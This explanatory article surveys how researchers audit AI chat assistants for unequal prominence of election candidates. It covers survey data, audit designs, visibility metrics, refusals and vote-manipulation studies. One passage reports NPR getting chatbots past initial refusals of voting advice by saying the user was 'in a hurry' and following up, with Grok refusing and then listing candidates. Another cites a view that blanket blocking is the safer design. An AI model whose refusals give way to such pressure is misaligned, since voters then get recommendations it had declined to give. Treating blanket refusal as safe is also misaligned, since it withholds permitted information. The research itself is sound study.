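# Sock-puppet audits of political visibility in AI assistants

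## Search engine audits and how chat assistants answer election questions

A sock-puppet audit tests an online system from the outside. Researchers set up simulated users (the sock puppets) whose settings and history they know completely, have each one ask the system the same questions, and compare the responses. They developed the method largely on search engines, but can also use it on chat assistants. These are deployed products such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Copilot, as distinct from the language models inside them, which are the programs that generate text.

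An audit of election answers compares political visibility, meaning how prominently an answer presents a candidate or party, whether favourably or not. For example, when a voter asks who is running for an office, an assistant might name one candidate first, give another half a line, and omit a third. Assistants may give candidates unequal prominence in this way, but it is hard for an outsider to prove. An assistant writes each answer afresh, so two voters who type the same words a minute apart may get different answers for reasons unrelated to politics.

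### How many people ask

By the 2026 US midterms, some voters were using assistants to research their ballots and even to decide whom to vote for, as NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) described. It is unclear how many did so, with estimates ranging from 8% to 40% of US adults.

The low figure comes from the Pew Research Center. Van Green (2026), in *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*, reported that 8% of U.S. adults were using chatbots for election information, and that most of them had looked for information about candidates or issues. Pew surveyed 5,273 adults between October 12 and 18, according to the news report *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026). The high figure comes from the National Conference on Citizenship and the Carter Center. A research group at Princeton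 compares the two figures in the Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) and attributes the difference to how pollsters ask the question.

The fivefold gap between the surveys probably comes from differences in their questions, since small changes in wording can shift answers a lot and sampling error on surveys of this size is only a couple of percentage points. Pew's figure covers what people were doing during one election. The polling firm Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026) reports an April survey that asked 1,000 adults about using chatbots to inform themselves about politics in general. In that survey, 56% said they never did, leaving about 44% who did so at least occasionally, but this could include people who asked about tariffs with no thought of voting. *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026) puts the share of voters who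 will seek out information from chatbots that autumn at 15%, but that is a forecast, and it covers voters rather than all adults.

The 8% is the most relevant of these numbers for an audit of candidates' visibility, but it probably undercounts the people exposed. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a February 2026 survey in which 49% of US adults used chatbots, 42% used them to search for information and 13% used them to get news. But 60% said they read the AI-written summaries at the top of search results. Somebody who types a candidate's name into Google and reads the summary has received an AI-written answer about the election, and may well tell a pollster that they have never asked a chatbot about it.

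### Kinds of audit

Economists at the US Department of Housing and Urban Development developed the audit study in the 1970s to detect racial discrimination in housing. In the best-known later example, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) sent employers fictitious résumés under white-sounding or Black-sounding names. Résumés with white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks. Because the researchers had written the résumés and controlled which name went on each, the name was the only systematic difference that could explain the gap.

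An algorithm audit applies the same idea to software. Metaxa, Park and colleagues (2021), in *Auditing Algorithms*, define it as "repeatedly querying an algorithm and observing its output" to draw conclusions about its hidden workings and possible effects. The auditor works from outside the company, with or without its consent. An audit studies the system rather than its users, unlike an A/B test, in which a company varies its product to see how people react. Its findings emerge only from many queries taken together. Their leading example is Latanya Sweeney's study of the advertisements Google showed beside searches for more than 2,000 real people's names. The ads were up to 25% more likely to suggest an arrest record when the name was typical of Black Americans. The searches could not establish why. Advertisers might have targeted the names, or Google's software might have learned which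 wording drew more clicks. An audit of candidates' visibility can likewise demonstrate a disparity, but not anyone's motive for it.

*Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014), which shares its title with the later survey, distinguishes five audit designs. They differ mainly in who sends the queries and who controls the characteristics of the user sending them.

In a code audit, researchers obtain the program and read it instead of sending it queries. Sandvig and colleagues doubted that this would reveal much even with full disclosure, because what a program does depends on its data. Reddit had published part of its ranking code, and expert programmers still disagreed in public about what that part did. A language model is harder to audit this way because its behaviour is encoded in billions of numerical parameters, and no line of code mentions a candidate.

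In a noninvasive user audit, real people answer questions about what they saw or donate their queries and results. The data are realistic, but the people differ in many ways at once. If Republicans and Democrats report getting different answers about a Senate race, they may have asked different questions.

In a scraping audit, a script sends queries without posing as an ordinary user. It may send them through an API, the developer interface that lets software query a model without the consumer app. According to the Princeton group, most election audits of language models have used an API, although the app a voter uses can behave quite differently. Scraping shows what a system returns, but as Sandvig and colleagues describe it, it doesn't randomly assign user characteristics, so it reveals little about causes.

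Sock-puppet audits let researchers control how users differ. Programs impersonate the users, so two puppets can be identical except for, say, their location. Search auditors also ran identical puppets to see how much results varied anyway. The method involves deception because researchers feed false users into a live system. Sandvig and colleagues expected the legal risk under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US anti-hacking law, to make the design impractical in many important cases. That now looks too pessimistic. Metaxa and colleagues cite a 2020 federal court ruling that discrimination studies of this kind do not violate the act, though companies' terms of service may still forbid them.

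Sandvig and colleagues preferred a crowdsourced audit, in which paid or volunteer humans do what the puppets would have done. The Algorithms+Elections Project ran a similar audit in the last days before the 2026 midterms. The group recruited 160 ChatGPT users in five states with competitive Senate races, and each installed a browser extension that sent a script of political questions through the participant's own account. These accounts held real conversation histories, which a new sock puppet lacks, but no researcher had designed those histories. By contrast, an auditor knows everything about a sock puppet, partly because it contains so little information.

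### What comes back

A search engine returns a ranked list of links, and a link's rank is a measure of its prominence. An auditor can compare two such lists by counting the links that appear in both and those that have changed position. Sandvig and colleagues describe how ranking mattered in SABRE, the reservation system that American Airlines built with IBM. Travel agents tended to pick the first flight on the screen, so the company listed American's flights first, until US regulators required in 1984 that such systems disclose their ordering criteria.

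An assistant returns one composed text, which may include many links. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) describes 151,872 answers from seven AI products with 1,571,181 citations, or about ten per answer. But a candidate's own website can be among those citations while the text spends four sentences on the opponent. Prominence therefore depends on the order of names, the space each one gets and who is missing, none of which comes with a ready-made numerical measure.

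### One question, step by step

When a voter in Columbus asks an assistant "Who is running for Senate in Ohio?", much of the work that produces the answer happens outside the language model. Hagar (2026), in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*, calls the surrounding software the harness, meaning the instructions, tools, memory and safeguards that connect a model to the world.

The harness first assembles the model's input. The input starts with the system prompt, a set of standing instructions from the company that the user does not normally see. It might tell the model to stay neutral on politics or to search the web for anything recent, and the company can rewrite it at any time. The input can also include facts about the user. The Princeton group notes that even with memory switched off, models can often access a user's full name, approximate location and usage data.

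If memory is on, the harness also gives the model information kept from earlier conversations. ChatGPT gathers this information from past chats without the user having to ask. It affects the answer as additional text in the model's input. For example, the model may receive the Ohio question along with a line stating that the user works in a steel plant and distrusts the newspapers.

Next comes the decision to search. A model on its own can only produce text, but one kind of text it can produce is a request to use a tool. The harness recognises the request, runs the search and hands back the results. If the model makes no such request, the answer has to come from its training data, which may predate the filing deadline. If it does, the model also writes the search query, and a query that happens to include the incumbent's name will probably bring back different pages from one that does not.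 (The voter's question is ambiguous as well, since Ohio has a state senate.)

Retrieval is the step in which the assistant fetches web pages or documents before writing. A search engine chooses which pages to offer, and the model draws on only some of them. Hagar isolated the model's selection by giving six models fixed search results for questions about the midterms. When the input contained a memory that the user preferred a certain publisher, that publisher appeared among the first three cited sources 33 to 39 percentage points more often. In real products, the range of sources for candidate questions can be quite narrow. *AI and Elections* (2026), a test of ChatGPT and Google's AI search answers by the US nonprofit States United, found an average of 5.61 Wikipedia links in each ChatGPT response about candidates for governor. In nearly every condition, answers about candidates contained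 no direct links to state election sites.

Then the model writes, one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. For every token i in its vocabulary it computes a score zᵢ, and in the standard scheme the software turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

In sampling, the model draws one token at random according to the probabilities it has calculated, appends it to the text, and repeats the calculation. The temperature, T, controls how random the draw is. When T is close to zero, the model nearly always picks the highest-scoring token, and higher values make the other tokens more likely to be drawn.

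Suppose an assistant samples its answers, with a 60% probability of naming candidate A first and a 40% probability of naming candidate B first. Two voters can then see different names first for reasons unrelated to their accounts. The difference grows as the answer continues, because everything the model writes afterwards depends on the first name. A single answer is therefore almost useless as evidence about who comes first, but an auditor who collects enough answers can estimate the 60–40 split, which is a real property of the system under those conditions.

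Separate filters can block, shorten or replace an answer before it reaches the screen, sometimes before the model has begun writing. Changes to how answers are displayed can have much the same effect. Around February 2, 2026, in the middle of States United's data collection, Google's AI began to answer many election questions with a bare list of links. Answers fell from an average of 224.5 words to nine. Written answers returned on some later days and then disappeared again, while spot checks suggested that questions on other subjects still got written summaries. An auditor counting candidates' names that week would have seen every candidate's visibility drop sharply at once. When States United asked Google's AI for the reason, it cited accuracy and making search more monetisable, but a model's account of its maker's product decisions is weak evidence.

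Auditors, like voters, see only the answer the assistant displays. Hagar works around this by running models inside an open harness that records every step, so the audit doesn't test the product that voters use.

When States United's testers asked who was running for governor, ChatGPT gave an incomplete list 88.9% of the time. In Arizona, which had at least nine declared candidates, every written answer from either company's product omitted at least one. States United treats this as a problem of stale information, and it may be only that. The omissions also affect candidates' visibility, and the percentage alone does not show whether the same people are left out each time. If they are, the assistant is giving them less prominence than their rivals, but if the omissions vary, sampling may explain most of them. To tell these cases apart, an outside auditor needs many answers to the same question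 and some assurance that nothing else differed between the users who asked it.

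## The questions asked and the visibility counted in the answers

When an auditor collects many answers to the same question, the choice of question affects whom the assistant names and how much space each person gets. "Who is running for Senate in Ohio?" leaves both open, while "What does Baker think about healthcare?" mostly settles them, since any sensible answer will mention Baker more than anyone else. Many voters would type neither question. Someone who asks for the best candidate for governor, or which Democrat can win, has already put a preference into the question, and an assistant may reasonably leave some people out.

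### What voters type

Most early audits of election searches used candidates' names or other phrases that the researchers had thought up. In *The Case for Voter-Centered Audits of Search Engines During Political Elections*, Mustafaraj, Lurie and Devine (2020) doubted that voters search this way and examined four small datasets to find out.

For the main one, they recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, shortly before the 2018 US midterms and asked them what they had searched for or would search for before the election. After discarding unusable submissions, they had 2,526 phrases from 392 eligible voters. Only 391 of the phrases, about 15%, named a candidate, and half of those added context to the name, as in "Bredeson stance on healthcare". A larger group concerned candidates without naming them, as in "Black democratic candidates Florida".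 An audit that uses only candidates' names therefore skips the stage at which voters find out who the candidates are, which is when an omission matters most.

Two coders agreed that 657 of the phrases (31%, apparently of the distinct phrases rather than of all 2,526) expressed a preference for or against someone or something, and 69% of the respondents had supplied at least one such phrase. The definition was broad, covering both "will Beto win" and phrases that show a bias only in context, like "diane feinstein's age". About two thirds of respondents asked for shortcuts such as a candidate's party, endorsements or poll numbers, which political scientists call information cues.

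An auditor who wants voters' wording probably has to ask voters, although taking partisan wording from politicians' speeches would be cheaper. An earlier audit of Google used 495 phrases from speeches. Mustafaraj and colleagues compared these with the voters' phrases and found seven exact matches, including "early voting" and "gun control". The speeches went back ten years, which may explain some of the mismatch.

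Their data from Google suggest that people also ask different things about different candidates. They collected the "related searches" that Google displayed for 185 women running for Congress or governor and for 215 Senate challengers. Searches about polls appeared for 55% of the women and 19% of the challengers, and searches about a husband appeared for 26% of the women. The two groups sought different offices, so gender may not explain the whole gap. Still, if voters tend to ask about one candidate's marriage and another's tax plan, realistic questions will produce unequal answers even from an impartial assistant.

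Finally, on the day of Virginia's 2019 primary, the researchers ran 40 of the voters' shorter queries on computers in Virginia and Massachusetts. Trivial changes in wording mattered; for example, Google's autocomplete offered almost entirely different suggestions for "who is running" and "who's running".

These were search phrases, averaging 3.2 words, and people write to chatbots differently. Mia Taylor, a voter in Los Angeles County, photographed her ballot and asked Claude, "So, who do I vote for here?", according to a New York Times article reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The 2018 phrases would therefore make a poor script for a chat audit, though an auditor could collect new ones in the same way.

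*A Dataset to Assess Microsoft Copilot Answers* (Romano, Angius and colleagues, 2024) describes the use of question templates to study Copilot during the 2023 Swiss, Bavarian and Hessian election campaigns. Political scientists, journalists and other experts met to work out what voters were likely to type, and the team turned their ideas into questions with slots for a party, a candidate or a topic. Filling the slots and translating the results gave 3,515 prompts in four languages. Most used strictly non-partisan language, and experts with no vote in these elections checked the wording. A smaller set used words such as "wokeness", borrowed from more politicised citizens. Templates give every party the same question, so a difference between the answers can't come from the wording around the name, but the experts may have guessed wrong about what voters ask.

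A visibility audit can use neutral questions, questions that name a candidate, and voters' own wording, provided it reports the results separately. Neutral questions show how an assistant divides space among candidates when the wording favours none of them. Questions that name a candidate, using the same template for each, mainly show whether the assistant answers as readily about one candidate as another, and which rivals it mentions unprompted. With voters' own wording, the auditor also has to decide who could legitimately appear in the answer. For example, the absence of Republicans is not evidence of bias if the voter asked for Democratic candidates.

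### Follow-up turns

Answers about elections often change when a chat continues after the first reply. Claude at first declined to tell Taylor whom to vote for, so she asked a more specific question.

Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) describes a similar test that NPR ran shortly before the 2026 midterms. Posing as three voters, NPR asked Meta AI, Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini about New York state races. The voters were a liberal in Brooklyn who cared about abortion rights, an independent in Brooklyn worried about the cost of living, and a conservative in western New York who opposed gun regulations. All five chatbots declined to recommend candidates when first asked. Telling them that the user was "in a hurry" overcame most of the refusals, and after two or three prompts every chatbot except Gemini had produced lists of candidates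 for both the liberal and the conservative. None did so for the independent. An audit that stopped after one turn would have recorded only refusals.

OpenAI objected that the test deliberately sought a particular response and did not represent how most voters use ChatGPT. Anthropic pointed out that requests for voting advice made up about 0.01% of US Claude conversations in one week of September. These are fair objections to any claim about how often voters receive such lists, which NPR's handful of conversations could not have measured. "Four out of five" is the number of products that produced such a list at least once. The lists also do not show uneven treatment of candidates, because the chatbots were matching names to preferences the user had stated.

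The result seems to hold elsewhere. BBC's *AI chatbots giving misleading voting advice in run-up to election* describes a test before an election to the Senedd, the Welsh parliament. Reporters gave six chatbots the details of three fictional voters. Some chatbots at first refused to say whom to vote for, but after follow-up prompts, all six recommended one or two parties to at least one of the voters.

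Sock puppets need a script written in advance, because an auditor who improvises follow-ups will push harder in some conversations than in others. It is simpler to send the same follow-up every time, whatever the assistant has written, and to score each turn separately. If the script sends a follow-up only after a refusal, the second-turn answers come only from conversations that began with a refusal, so the auditor can't compare them directly with the first-turn answers. Each run also needs a fresh conversation, because the earlier turns are part of the model's input when it writes the next answer.

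### Measures of visibility

Suppose Adams, Baker and Cole are on the ballot for an office, and an assistant's answer about the race mentions Adams five times, Baker three times and Cole not at all. Baker appears first, though, and gets 70 of the 120 words about candidates, while Adams gets the other 50. For each candidate i, mᵢ is the number of times the answer mentions the candidate, wᵢ is the number of words about the candidate, and nᵢ is 1 if the answer names the candidate and 0 if it doesn't.

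| Measure | Formula | Adams | Baker | Cole |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named at all | nᵢ | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Mention share, counting every mention | mᵢ / Σⱼ mⱼ | 62.5% | 37.5% | 0% |
| Mention share, counting each name once per answer | nᵢ / Σⱼ nⱼ | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Order of first mention | position | 2nd | 1st | none |
| Share of words | wᵢ / Σⱼ wⱼ | 42% | 58% | 0% |

Adams leads if the auditor counts every mention, Baker leads on words and on order, and the two tie if each name counts once. None of these results is wrong. An answer like this might describe Baker's career in one long paragraph and mention Adams repeatedly in short comparisons. The rule for what counts as a mention can also reverse a result. If pronouns count, and the paragraph about Baker contains four that refer to Baker, then Baker has seven of the twelve mentions and overtakes Adams. An auditor who chose the measure after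 seeing the answers could therefore declare either candidate the favourite, so auditors must choose it beforehand, preferably in a public plan.

Cole has zeros because Cole is on the ballot list but not in the answer. A reader with only the answer would think the race had two candidates. Shares add up to 100% even when a candidate is missing, so software that collected only the names in the answer would report 62.5% for Adams and 37.5% for Baker, with no sign of a third candidate.

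Most of these measures extend easily to a large collection of answers. The average of nᵢ is the candidate's naming rate, and the fraction of answers that name the candidate first measures order. Mention share is harder to extend because adding up mentions across answers and averaging each answer's share can give different results. Suppose a long answer mentions Adams 15 times and Baker 5 times, and a short one mentions only Baker, twice. Adding up all the mentions gives Adams 15 out of 22, or 68%. Averaging the two answers' shares gives Adams 37.5%, because the short answer now counts as much as the long one. Averaging is usually better if each answer represents one voter's experience.

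Citations need a separate measure, so the auditor lists the candidates' official sites and calculates the fraction of answers that link to each candidate's site. Campaigns are interested in these citations too. NOTUS, a news site that covers US politics, reports that two chief analytics officers from Kamala Harris's 2024 campaign have built a tool that tracks what Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT say about candidates in each state and which sources they use.

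A recommendation is the most consequential kind of visibility, and the auditor can score it as 1 or 0 for each candidate, counting a place on a shortlist as a recommendation. The New Republic describes how Robert Siebelink, a Californian Democrat with 61 candidates for governor on his ballot, uploaded it to Claude and asked who fitted his values. Claude helped him narrow the race to two Democrats. Because he had asked for a narrower choice, being left out doesn't by itself give the other 59 candidates grounds for complaint. They might have grounds if a sock puppet with the same stated values received a different pair when its ballot listed the names in a different order.

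### Visibility, slant, sentiment and accuracy

An answer might open with Adams's trial for fraud, spend 90 of its 120 words on it, and then add that Baker and Cole are also running. Adams comes first and has 75% of the words. On these measures Adams is by far the most visible candidate, even though the coverage is unfavorable.

An auditor measuring visibility shouldn't call that an advantage. Sentiment, the tone of what the answer says about the candidate, is a separate variable. Subtracting hostile mentions from friendly ones would merge sentiment with visibility and lose information, because a net score of zero could mean either that the answer praised and attacked Adams equally or that it never mentioned Adams. An auditor can instead count the mentions first and then code the tone of each one, which leaves no tone to code for Cole, who has no mentions.

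Slant is the political lean of a system's output as a whole, and researchers can measure it without asking about any candidate. Researchers at Brookings, a US think tank, gave seven chatbots political quizzes that place people on a partisan scale. *MIT researchers studied 16 million election-related AI responses* (Kulp, 2025) describes a project that put 12,000 questions to a dozen language models almost daily during the 2024 US campaign. One finding was that the traits the models associated with each candidate shifted over time. A model could associate Cole with honesty and competence when asked about Cole, but rarely mention Cole unprompted.

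Accuracy is also separate from visibility. The company Forum AI put more than 3,100 questions to four chatbots, and nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). An answer with no errors could still discuss only Adams, while a false report that Cole has withdrawn from the race counts as a mention of Cole.

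Omissions are harder to classify. If the voter asked who is running, an answer without Cole is both incomplete and unequal. If the voter asked for the main candidates, leaving out Cole might be accurate, and whether it is fair depends on what the auditor thinks Cole was entitled to. Some coding schemes don't separate omissions from other kinds of imbalance. Romano and colleagues labelled 103 of 1,374 answers (7%) as politically imbalanced, either because they discussed only one party's positions when several were relevant or because they adopted one party's language. That figure therefore mixes visibility with slant, and separating the two requires going back to the answers.

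### Extracting the names

Auditors can count names by hand in a few hundred answers, but for tens of thousands they are likely to use another language model to read the answers. They give the model each answer with the ballot list, and ask it to return every mention of a politician as an exact quotation, with the matching candidate's identifier. A simple program can then check that each quotation occurs in the answer, which catches mentions the model invented. The program should also count the mentions, since language models can miscount.

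Aliases cause many of the errors that remain. A list that says "Robert O'Rourke" will not help much with "Beto", the name some voters used for him in the 2018 survey. Answers also use surnames that two politicians share, or phrases like "the incumbent", which identify a candidate only to a reader who knows who holds the office. Minor-party candidates may be mentioned only as a group. An answer that ends with "several third-party candidates are also running" refers indirectly to Cole, and the extracting model may count this in one answer and ignore it in the next unless its instructions say which to do.

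Politicians who are not candidates in the race, such as a president who has endorsed somebody, need a separate category. If the invented answer also mentioned the president twice, and the extractor counted those as candidate mentions, Adams's share would fall from 62.5% to 50% even though the text about Adams had not changed.

Errors that affect candidates unevenly are more serious than those that affect every candidate equally, because they can create a difference in measured visibility that isn't in the answers. Suppose a set of answers mentions two candidates equally often, but the extractor catches every mention of one and only 80% of the other's, perhaps because the second has an unusual nickname. The measured shares will be 56% and 44%. Collecting more answers won't help, because the extractor will make the same error in those too.

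So somebody has to check the extractor by hand. Two people read a sample of answers independently, without seeing the model's output, and mark the mentions themselves. The sample should deliberately include plenty of answers that might name minor candidates, because a purely random one may contain hardly any. Before comparing the people with the model, the auditor should find out how well they agree with each other. The usual statistic is Cohen's kappa:

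κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the proportion of cases on which the coders agree and pₑ is the proportion on which they would agree by chance. Suppose each coder finds Cole in 10 of 100 answers and they agree on 94 of the 100. Two coders who each marked 10 answers at random would agree on about 82, since both would mostly be writing "no". Kappa is (0.94 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.67, which is much lower than the raw agreement of 0.94.

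Mustafaraj and colleagues' two coders reached a kappa of 0.68 when they first judged which search phrases were biased, and 0.88 after they compared notes and revised their labels. The first figure better indicates how clear the task was, because the second reflects discussion. Romano and colleagues used thirteen trained experts, but only one had to read each answer, with a second consulted when the first could not decide. This saved work but produced no agreement figure for the labels as a whole.

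After the human coders resolve their disagreements, the auditor compares the model's output with their final coding for each candidate. Precision is the fraction of the model's reported mentions that are real, and recall is the fraction of real mentions that the model found. Recall can be 97% overall but only 60% for Cole if Cole is rarely mentioned.

### Refusals

When an assistant declines to answer a question about a candidate, that candidate gets no visibility, except perhaps for being named in the refusal. Deleting refusals because they seem to contain nothing to measure can hide the inequality that the audit is meant to detect.

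Say an auditor puts the same 100 questions about Adams and about Baker to an assistant, which refuses 10 of the questions about Adams and 50 of those about Baker. Whenever it does answer, it mentions the relevant candidate four times. Without the refusals, Adams and Baker tie at four mentions per answer. With the refusals included as zeros, Adams has 360 mentions and Baker 200, and Adams's share is 64%. In general:

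mentions per question = (1 − refusal rate) × mentions per answered question

An auditor should report all three quantities, because they describe different things. Both candidates do equally well when the assistant answers, but a voter who asks about Baker is much less likely to get an answer. Deleting refusals can also distort the tone of the remaining answers. If an assistant refuses only the questions about Baker's scandals, the remaining answers will make its treatment of Baker look kinder than its treatment of Adams.

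Refusals can also drop out of an average without anyone deciding to delete them. If an answer names nobody, its mention share is zero divided by zero, which has no value, and most software skips missing values when averaging.

Refusal rates can differ enormously between conditions that seem politically irrelevant, such as the language of the prompt. Stanusch, Çetin and colleagues (2025), in *DSA, AIA, and LLMs*, studied what they call active moderation, in which an extra layer on top of the model blocks the answer and displays a stock reply. They wrote 100 prompts in English, half about the 2024 European Parliament election and half about that year's US presidential election, and translated them into nine other languages. They submitted each version to Copilot twice, for a total of 2,000 queries. Copilot blocked 93% of the English prompts about the European election but only 23% of the Greek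 ones. For the US election, it blocked 96% in English and 20% in German. An auditor who discarded the blocked answers and compared these two languages on the US election would be comparing 80% of the German answers with 4% of the English ones, and that 4% would be unlikely to be typical.

The products also differed. In a smaller manual test with 100 queries in five languages, Gemini answered only 2% of the prompts, while ChatGPT blocked very few. To find out what triggered the blocking in Copilot, Stanusch and colleagues also tested prompts that were identical except for the keywords. Across five languages, Copilot blocked 71.8% of the versions with European terms and 91% of those with American ones. However, a separate comparison of 20 matched prompts in ten languages showed an overall difference of only 2%. When the researchers repeated some of the European prompts three months later, the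 blocking rate had fallen from 90% to 30% in English and from 80% to 28% in Polish. The 2024 rates therefore can't be used to estimate how often today's products refuse, but refusals could bias an audit of those products in the same way.

Stanusch and colleagues would prefer strict and consistent blocking because they consider it safer than letting chatbots spread errors about elections. Such blocking would also make visibility equal by every measure, because everybody would score zero.

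Many evasive answers are less clear-cut than a stock reply. The codebook that Romano and colleagues used for Copilot distinguishes refusals, deflections, in which the chatbot answers a related question instead, and "shields", in which it answers but adds a disclaimer. They classed 39% of the labelled answers as evasive. Deflections and shielded answers can still name candidates. Even an explicit refusal can be followed by names. In NPR's test, Grok insisted that it could not and would not tell the user whom to vote for, then quickly gave a list when asked a follow-up question. According to Bot Mutiny, researchers on another chatbot study call such answers "leaky refusals". The data therefore need separate columns for whether the assistant refused and whom it named.

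Auditors should treat technical failures as missing data, not as refusals. The Copilot researchers ran into CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep out automated visitors, and sometimes the page loaded without a chat window. A real voter would have solved the puzzle or reloaded the page. Auditors should repeat the affected queries if possible and report the number of failures.

### Whether prominence moves votes

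The best-known evidence that unequal prominence affects voters comes from search engines. In 2015 Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson published experiments on what they called the search engine manipulation effect. Participants stated which candidate they preferred, looked through results on a mock search engine, and stated their preference again. In the first experiments, they were Americans choosing between two Australian politicians they knew very little about. Everyone had access to the same 30 documents, but some people saw those favourable to candidate A at the top and others saw those favourable to candidate B.

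Epstein and Robertson reported the results as "vote manipulation power". *The Video Manipulation Effect (VME)*, a later paper on the order of YouTube videos, defines this as the percentage increase in the number of participants who prefer the favoured candidate. If x people prefer that candidate before the search and x′ afterwards, it is (x′ − x) / x. Zweig's critique of the 2015 paper, *Watching the watchers*, works through the first experiment. In the two groups that saw biased rankings, which had 34 people each, supporters of the favoured candidate rose from 31 to 46. That is a vote manipulation power of 48%, from a net change of 15 people out of 68.

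Zweig's main objection is that vote manipulation power adds up shifts towards different candidates, although a real search engine could favour only one of them at a time. With three candidates, the measure can exceed 100%. This affects how one reads the most realistic of the experiments, which took place in India during the 2014 general election and had 2,150 participants, as Communications of the ACM reports. The favoured candidates gained 77 supporters on top of 728, so their vote manipulation power was 10.6%. As a share of everyone in each group, the same gain was between 2% and 4%.

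The claim that biased rankings can shift "20% or more" of undecided voters comes from an experiment in India. Epstein and Robertson reached 19.8% there by leaving out participants who had moved away from the favoured candidate, reasoning that a search engine could identify such people and show them something else. The often-quoted figure of 80% comes from one of many demographic subgroups. Zweig concludes that the effect exists but is much smaller than advertised, and that a few percent could still matter in elections as close as American ones often are. That seems right, though the Indian experiment had no control group, so some of the 77 might have changed their minds after reading any results.

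Answer boxes and voice assistants resemble chatbots more closely, since they give one answer instead of a list. In *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)*, Epstein, Lee and colleagues (2022) tested both on 1,736 Americans, again with Australian candidates. A biased answer box above a balanced set of search results had a vote manipulation power of 38.6%. For a simulated voice assistant, the figure was 43.8% after one biased answer, 59.5% after four and 65.8% after six. In the control groups, where the bias alternated between the candidates, votes changed by 7.1% at most.

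Slanted answers produced these large effects. One answer box read "Julia Gillard is the better candidate". The voice assistant's answers were nearly identical in both conditions, except that the names were swapped. In one version, Scott Morrison wanted closer relations with the United States and Bill Shorten wanted more trade with Russia and China, and in the other their positions were reversed. Both versions mentioned both men and gave each a sentence, so a visibility audit of those answers would have found almost no difference.

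The other difficulty is that the participants knew little about the candidates. Epstein and colleagues chose Australian candidates so that every American participant would be undecided. In the test with balanced search results, Gillard averaged 1.68 on a ten-point scale of familiarity and her opponent, Tony Abbott, 2.23. From the 38.6% in that test, they calculated that biased answers could shift more than 2.9 million votes in a US national election. That assumes real undecided voters respond like Americans who know next to nothing about Gillard or Abbott. The smaller effect in India suggests that most would not, at least in a prominent race. The assumption is better for a state assembly seat or a judgeship, where voters may know nothing about either candidate and may be more tempted to ask an assistant.

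Later work has mostly extended the same design. *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?* (2024), a close replication led by Epstein, notes that researchers have reproduced the search effect several times. *The Multiple Platforms Effect (MPE)* (2025) cites experiments in which the effects of repeated exposure to similarly biased content added up, including on a simulated voice assistant. These studies make it more credible that one-sided information can sway people who know little about a subject, but they don't isolate the effect of prominence.

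A direct test would keep the sentences about Adams and Baker the same and change only their order or length, or remove Cole. Removal is the most important case for an audit of assistants. The answer bot experiments could not have covered it because every participant had read a short neutral biography of both candidates before asking anything, and so already knew that both existed.

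## The baselines against which visibility is called uneven

Suppose an assistant answers many questions about a race with three candidates, and Adams gets 50% of the mentions, Baker 35% and Cole 15%. Cole's campaign complains of bias because an even split would have given Cole a third. Adams's campaign replies that Cole is polling at 10% and has had more than enough attention. The campaigns agree on the numbers but disagree about the baseline, the distribution of visibility that an audit treats as expected.

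### From a gap to a bias

Complaints like this have the form "visibility differs from X, therefore the system is biased", where X is the baseline. The argument needs four premises:

1. The answers gave the candidates the shares of visibility that the auditor measured.
2. An unbiased system would have given them the shares in X.
3. The gap between the two sets of shares is too large to be chance or counting error.
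4. The system caused the gap, rather than something outside it, such as the auditor's choice of questions.

A careful count supports the first premise and enough repeats support the third, but data about the answers cannot establish the second. The second premise can either mean that the candidates deserve the shares in X or predict that a system with no lean of its own would produce them. People who propose equal shares usually mean that the candidates deserve them. Media shares work better as a prediction, because assistants learn from news articles and often retrieve them. An assistant that exactly matched lopsided media shares would be unbiased in the predictive sense, but Cole could still reasonably call it unfair.

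The fourth premise depends on whether the system includes web search as well as the language model. If an assistant searches the web and finds pages that are mostly about Adams, the language model may have summarised them faithfully. That matters to anyone trying to fix the model, but the voter reads an answer about Adams either way.

Now suppose that polls put the three candidates at 45%, 45% and 10%, and that the news media divide their mentions 55%, 30% and 15%. Subtracting each baseline from the assistant's mention shares gives these gaps, in percentage points:

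| Baseline | Adams | Baker | Cole | Most under-represented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal thirds | +16.7 | +1.7 | −18.3 | Cole |
| Polls (45/45/10) | +5 | −10 | +5 | Baker |
| Media (55/30/15) | −5 | +5 | 0 | Adams |

The answers haven't changed, but each candidate can now point to a baseline on which they are the victim.

Auditors can compare a candidate's visibility with the baseline by subtraction or by ratio, and the results can differ. Against the polls, Adams and Cole are both five points over, but Cole has 1.5 times the expected share and Adams only 1.1 times. Ratios better show what has happened to a minor candidate, although they become unstable when the expected share is close to zero. Auditors have to choose the method of comparison in advance, along with the baseline and the measure of visibility.

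### Equal shares, past votes and polls

The case for equal shares is that every candidate on the ballot has met the same legal conditions, and voters are entitled to consider every candidate. Equal shares also require no data and don't reward candidates for already being well known.

Equal space works poorly for long ballots. If an assistant divided an answer equally among the 61 candidates for governor of California, each would get about 1.6% of it, which would be of little use to a voter comparing policies. Naming every candidate is much more workable than giving each the same space. An assistant asked who is running can list everyone, as the ballot does, and then say more about some candidates than others.

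Past votes are official and precise, and events during the campaign can't change them. But newcomers have no past votes. If Cole is an independent who has never run before, Cole's expected share is zero and every mention counts as excess. Past votes are also a poor guide when the candidates have changed, since Baker may have inherited a party's nomination without its previous candidate's popularity.

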